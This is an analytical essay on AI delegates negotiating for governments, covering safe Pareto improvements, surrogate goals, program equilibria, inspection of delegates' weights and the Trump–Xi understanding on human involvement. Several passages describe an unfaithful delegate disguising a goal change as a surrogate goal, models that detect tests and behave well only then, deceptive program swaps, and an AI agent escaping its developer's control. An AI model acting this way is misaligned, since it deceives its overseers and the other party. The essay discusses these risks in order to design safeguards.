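A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page gives three reasons why an agent might do better by staying out of a safe Pareto improvement. Taking part may encourage higher demands, staying out may signal aggressiveness, and the sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

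When the players could change their delegates' goals, they disagreed about which improvement was best in only 0.2% of all the random games, compared with 8.4% when they used token games and side payments. Payments make more improvements possible, but they also give the players more to disagree about.

The theory also has a gap, which Oesterheld has pointed out. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default instructions, but a principal may prefer a third option. Bob does better with a surrogate goal than by leaving his delegate as it was, but he might do better still by training the delegate to resist threats. DiGiovanni suggests looking for changes that help every side whatever strategies they start with, even if those strategies are conditional programs that read each other.

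People have sometimes accepted substitutes for battle. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy and escaping. Modern governments would need much stronger assurances before they let such a contest decide who controls a province.

According to the agenda, advanced AI systems are likely to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but early decisions could make this impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even to prevent something worse. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human, and sees little danger in it. The danger may be greater with an unfaithful delegate, which could call some other change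 a surrogate goal.

Delegates may not find these arrangements on their own. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported an informal impression that models were mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts behind safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. Models have improved since. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes early work on testing for clear mistakes of this kind.

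### Opponents who want to do harm

So far, Alice has wanted the market and seen the adverts as an expense. If she also enjoys hurting Bob, burning money is a poor substitute for running them.

Suppose Alice counts a tenth of Bob's losses as her own gain. Spending $100 on adverts would hurt him by $500, so the net cost to her is only $50. Bob can still deflect the threat if his delegate treats Alice burning $50 as equivalent to her spending $100 on adverts. But if she counts a fifth of his losses as her own gain, the adverts have no net cost to her, and she has no reason to hold back even if he leaves the market. A surrogate goal can't help in that case, because she is no longer using the adverts to bargain.

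Modest ill will is enough here because the adverts do five times as much damage as they cost. Many weapons are similarly destructive for their cost. An attack can also be useful to a state that feels no ill will. Bombing an airfield weakens the enemy in the next war, but burning money does not, so the victim would have to make the substitute more attractive.

In the extreme case of a zero-sum dispute, no substitute can help both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that even the contract with an outside investor brings no safe improvement if every outcome the players might reach has the same total payoff and no discarded option has a higher total.

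Some spite may come from competitive training rather than from the principals. Better training could remove it, and a harmless substitute might then work between two states that want territory more than revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a separate research programme on how spitefulness, sadism and a taste for punishment emerge in language models.

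## Mutual inspection, conditional promises and human approval

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes his delegate has one, and a promise not to rearm helps only if the other side believes it. Enemies are unlikely to start trusting each other, but they might let each other inspect their delegates before the delegates act.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In the rearming game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B get 60 and 40 if both keep the deal and 50 and 30 if both rearm. Each government could hand the decision to a program that reads the other government's program before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different one.

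One short program that works keeps the deal if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise rearms. If both governments submit it, both keep the deal. If A instead submits a program that rearms, B's program rearms too, and A gets 50 instead of 60. B would likewise drop from 40 to 30 if it were the one to submit a program that rearms. Neither side needs a court, because the program carries out the punishment.

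Checking that the two programs' text matches is a fragile test. One extra space in A's copy would make both sides rearm, and two governments that each wrote their own peaceful program would also fail the test.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a sturdier program, which keeps the deal only if it finds a proof of limited length that the other program will keep it too. Nobody can exploit this program, because its proof system proves only true statements.

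Two copies of it seem to face a circular problem, since each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves this problem. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here, a proof that both copies cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it if the limit on proof length is large enough.

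A more trusting program would keep the deal unless it found a proof that the other side would rearm. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the trusting program keeps the deal when it meets the cautious one, but the cautious one rearms. If A used the trusting program and B the cautious one, A would get 45 and B 50. A state is therefore safer if it requires proof that the other side will keep the deal before keeping it itself.

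Another approach is for a program to keep the deal unconditionally 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate how the other program would act towards it and copy that action. The unconditional 5% stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If A cheated by always rearming, it would get 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 50 = 51 on average, less than 60. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this design works poorly with more than two players. Even with two, it can't support every outcome that matching programs can.

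### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. In the rearming game, A can secure 50 and B can secure 30, so 60–40 qualifies. Two other arrangements also qualify. If B keeps the deal and A rearms half the time, the arrangement is worth 65 to A and 32.5 to B. If A keeps the deal and B rearms half the time, it is worth 52.5 to A and 45 to B.

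The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the sides will choose. Reading each other's programs makes their promises believable, but they still have to agree on what to promise. If A's program accepts only the arrangement worth 65 to A, and B's accepts only the one worth 45 to B, both sides rearm. Mutual rearmament also remains an equilibrium, because if B's program always rearms, A can do no better than to rearm too.

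### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for a way to reduce the losses when programs make incompatible demands. In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. Not meeting is worth nothing to either. Each principal expects the other's program to give way, so each submits a program that insists on that principal's favourite slot, and they never meet.

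Their remedy is to add a renegotiation step to each program:

1. Each program contains a default program, which makes whatever demands the principal would have made anyway.
2. If both programs can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both sides as the default result.
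4. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is on both. If not, they play their defaults.

A program's list can depend on the other program's list. Otherwise, a program that always offered the third slot might end up with it even when its favourite slot would have been acceptable to the other program.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no principal has a reason to avoid a program that guarantees a minimum payoff. This minimum is the principal's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those on the Pareto frontier. Here the efficient outcomes are the first two slots, so the minimum is 1 for each principal, which the third slot provides.

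Even a principal that bargains hard can accept this minimum, because it gives the opponent no more than the opponent's worst efficient deal. The opponent therefore has little reason to become tougher in response. But the proof assumes that principals are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, which is a strong assumption when the principals are enemies.

The guaranteed minimum can also be low. In the territorial game of Chicken, A's worst efficient payoff is 45 and B's is 25, compared with 40 and 20 from war. A lottery with a one-in-four chance of the 60–40 split and a three-in-four chance of war would give both sides these minimum payoffs. If the delegates could agree on any split in the bargaining range, A's worst efficient deal would be worth 40 and B's 20, the same as war, so the guarantee would add nothing. The guarantee helps most when there are only a few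 possible deals and even the worst of them is much better than failure.

### Language models that read each other's plans

Reading arbitrary code used to be very hard for programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names with meaningless ones. Newer models may do better, but nobody wrote these programs to deceive a hostile reader.

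In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other for ten rounds, and from the second round on could revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. The agents instructed to deceive used feints but did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved, a record that two states in their first crisis would not have.

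Delegates could exchange plans in ordinary language instead of code. Glass wrote nine strategies for deciding whether to share 60 units equally or keep them all, and asked a language model to apply each strategy after reading the other side's strategy. The strategy of sharing only with strategies that would share in return did best, and the strategy of never sharing did worst. Three models acting as judge agreed with one another on 94% to 98% of decisions.

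Two of the well-meaning strategies punished each other. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other refused to share with anyone who would take from a generous player. States that could read each other's policies perfectly could still clash in this way over sanctions, if A punished every country that traded with an aggressor and B punished every country that cut off a neutral one.

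Delegates might not need to reveal this much. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents saw only a score for how similar they were to the other player, which could lead them to cooperate. But hostile states would have a reason to fake such a score.

### Whether the inspected delegate is the real one

Before A relies on an inspection, it has to know that B will use the model A examined, and that the model's behavior can be predicted from its weights (the numbers that training produces). B will want the same assurance about A's delegate. Neither will agree to an inspection that gives away its own secrets.

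Duclaux and colleagues proved a result that makes the first requirement very strict. If each side can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the stable outcomes, leaving aside random strategies, are the same as they would be without inspection, so both sides rearm in the rearming game.

B could publish a hash of its model's weights, which would let A check later that B had not changed the file. But the hash wouldn't show that this file was running during the talks. To verify that, A would need inspectors at B's data centre or hardware that both sides trusted. B could also secretly change the delegate's instructions without changing the weights, so A would have to inspect the instructions too.

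Even the right weights are hard to interpret. Nobody can prove how a large language model will behave in a crisis, as they could for a ten-line program. A could test B's model, but a model that detects a test might behave well only during the test. According to Duclaux and colleagues, tests deter cheating only if the model can't distinguish them from the real situation. The tests would also have to cover the languages and instructions B will use, since changing either has altered models' behaviour in simulated crises.

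In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much each side needed to know about the other. When programs needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, an inspection that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's program led to no cooperation, while one that removed 48% led to full cooperation in every run. When programs needed only 50% confidence, removing 7% or 14% was enough, depending on the type of evidence. When they needed certainty, only complete transparency worked. The exact thresholds depend on those eight programs, but enemies are likely to demand high confidence, so a partial inspection might not get them to cooperate at all.

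One way round the problem is to inspect something simpler than the model. The two delegates could write a short program that both governments can read, and have it run on a computer that both trust. The program could enforce only promises about things it controls. For example, it could release a deposit from a neutral bank if the border stays quiet, but it couldn't stop a general from sending in troops.

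Inspection can also expose secrets. If B gets a copy of A's delegate, B can practise negotiating against it and may find the lowest offer A would accept. A sealed machine could test the delegate and report only whether it passed. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts began developing a similar system to measure plutonium from nuclear weapons without showing inspectors the classified details. A test for AI delegates would be harder to design, because experts know which properties of plutonium to measure but not which properties of a model would guarantee that it keeps a promise.

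### Secrets disclosed on conditions

Inspection could also help when the sides have private information, but a side that reveals a weakness may get a worse deal. A program that uses conditional disclosure reveals a secret only if the other program is bound to use it in an agreed way. DiGiovanni and Clifton developed a theory of such programs in 2023.

In the earlier example where war would cost B either 30 or 10, A gets 74 on average without reliable information and 82 if B simply reveals its cost. B gets 18 either way.

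B's program could instead offer to reveal the cost only if A's program is bound to demand 86 when the cost is 30 and 66 when it is 10. A would then get 78 on average and B 22, so both would gain 4 and there would be no war. B would have a reason to disclose either cost, since each demand leaves it 4 better off than war.

This avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem because A can check what B reveals. In many disputes A couldn't do so, because B may have put false figures in the files that a program would read. Some secrets would also remain useful to the other side after the deal. If Japan had shown Russia its war plan in 1904 in return for a fair settlement, Russia could have kept the settlement and prepared for the plan. A trusted machine that read both sides' secrets, announced only the deal and then erased everything would reduce this danger.

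### The Trump–Xi understanding

Governments have so far said more about keeping people in charge than about inspecting each other's models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about the result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying they agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

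Bessent also gave a narrower version, in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI that chose the target of a single drone strike might violate the first version but not the second. AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" without saying what they are. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

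In his remarks, Bessent didn't say what counts as a major operation, what a person must do to be "involved", or how either government could check that the other is complying. He also didn't say whether the understanding covers negotiation. A delegate that issued an ultimatum might make an operation much more likely without launching one.

The two governments have also discussed warning each other about AI incidents. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls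 on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust was an obstacle.

Accounts of what followed differ. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel and a regular dialogue, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment. Trump and Xi are due to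 meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Such a channel would work best when both sides want the truth known, for example if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in both countries. It would be less useful after a missile strike, when B would doubt A's claim that it was an accident. A could make the message more believable by standing down its other launchers while it talks, because that would hinder any second strike it was planning.

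### Approval under time pressure

A government can let its agent take small steps alone and require approval for larger ones. If both agents in the earlier spiral of retaliation needed approval to do more than 30 units of harm, they would stop after the fourth reply, at about 29 units, and their governments could take over.

The rule is risky if only one side follows it. If A's delegate waits an hour for approval and B's does not, B can use the hour to attack. To avoid this, A may give its delegate standing permission to retaliate, which removes the safeguard when it matters most. A delay before accepting a treaty is much safer than a delay before defending against an attack, so governments could adopt the treaty delay without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

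An opponent can also create time pressure on purpose. B might offer a deal that expires in ten minutes, hoping A's officials will approve it without thinking. If A has announced that its delegate can't accept anything for 24 hours, B gains nothing from the deadline. The delay might also help if A's officials rely on AI advice, since some models became far more aggressive in simulated crises with deadlines.

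### Officials who rely on the delegate's advice

Human approval provides little protection if the person simply accepts what the machine recommends. Suppose an official catches 80% of dangerous mistakes when reading carefully, but has time to read only one in four recommendations that way and approves the rest. The official then stops only 20% of the mistakes.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system wrongly classified a British jet as an incoming missile. The crew operating the system made the decision to fire but did not catch the error, and both airmen were killed. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. That expectation gave him a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the satellite system.

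Officials reviewing a delegate's advice need the same kind of independence. They could write down their own view of a crisis before seeing the recommendation, and get some of their information from people who don't use the delegate. They could also ask the delegate the same question several times, since its answers may vary. These steps take time, so they won't help much if an official has only two minutes to decide.

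### The bargaining value of tied hands

Human approval also changes the share a state can get. Suppose A's parliament has to ratify any deal and will reject a share below 65. If B knows this, it should offer 65, because keeping 35 is better than the 20 it can expect from war. A then gets 5 more than under the Nash solution without its delegate having to bluff.

If B's parliament insists on at least 40, the two requirements add up to 105, and the states go to war even though many deals would be better for both than war. Legislatures can therefore end up in a commitment race too. But they act slowly and in public, which gives each government time to notice the clash and seek a compromise.

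A leader's power to call off an attack makes A's threats less believable, whereas a parliament's power to refuse a deal makes A's demands more believable. If B expects A's leader to back down, it may hold out for a better deal. In a dispute over a small piece of territory, that is a small disadvantage to accept in order to keep an AI from starting a war that neither government wants.
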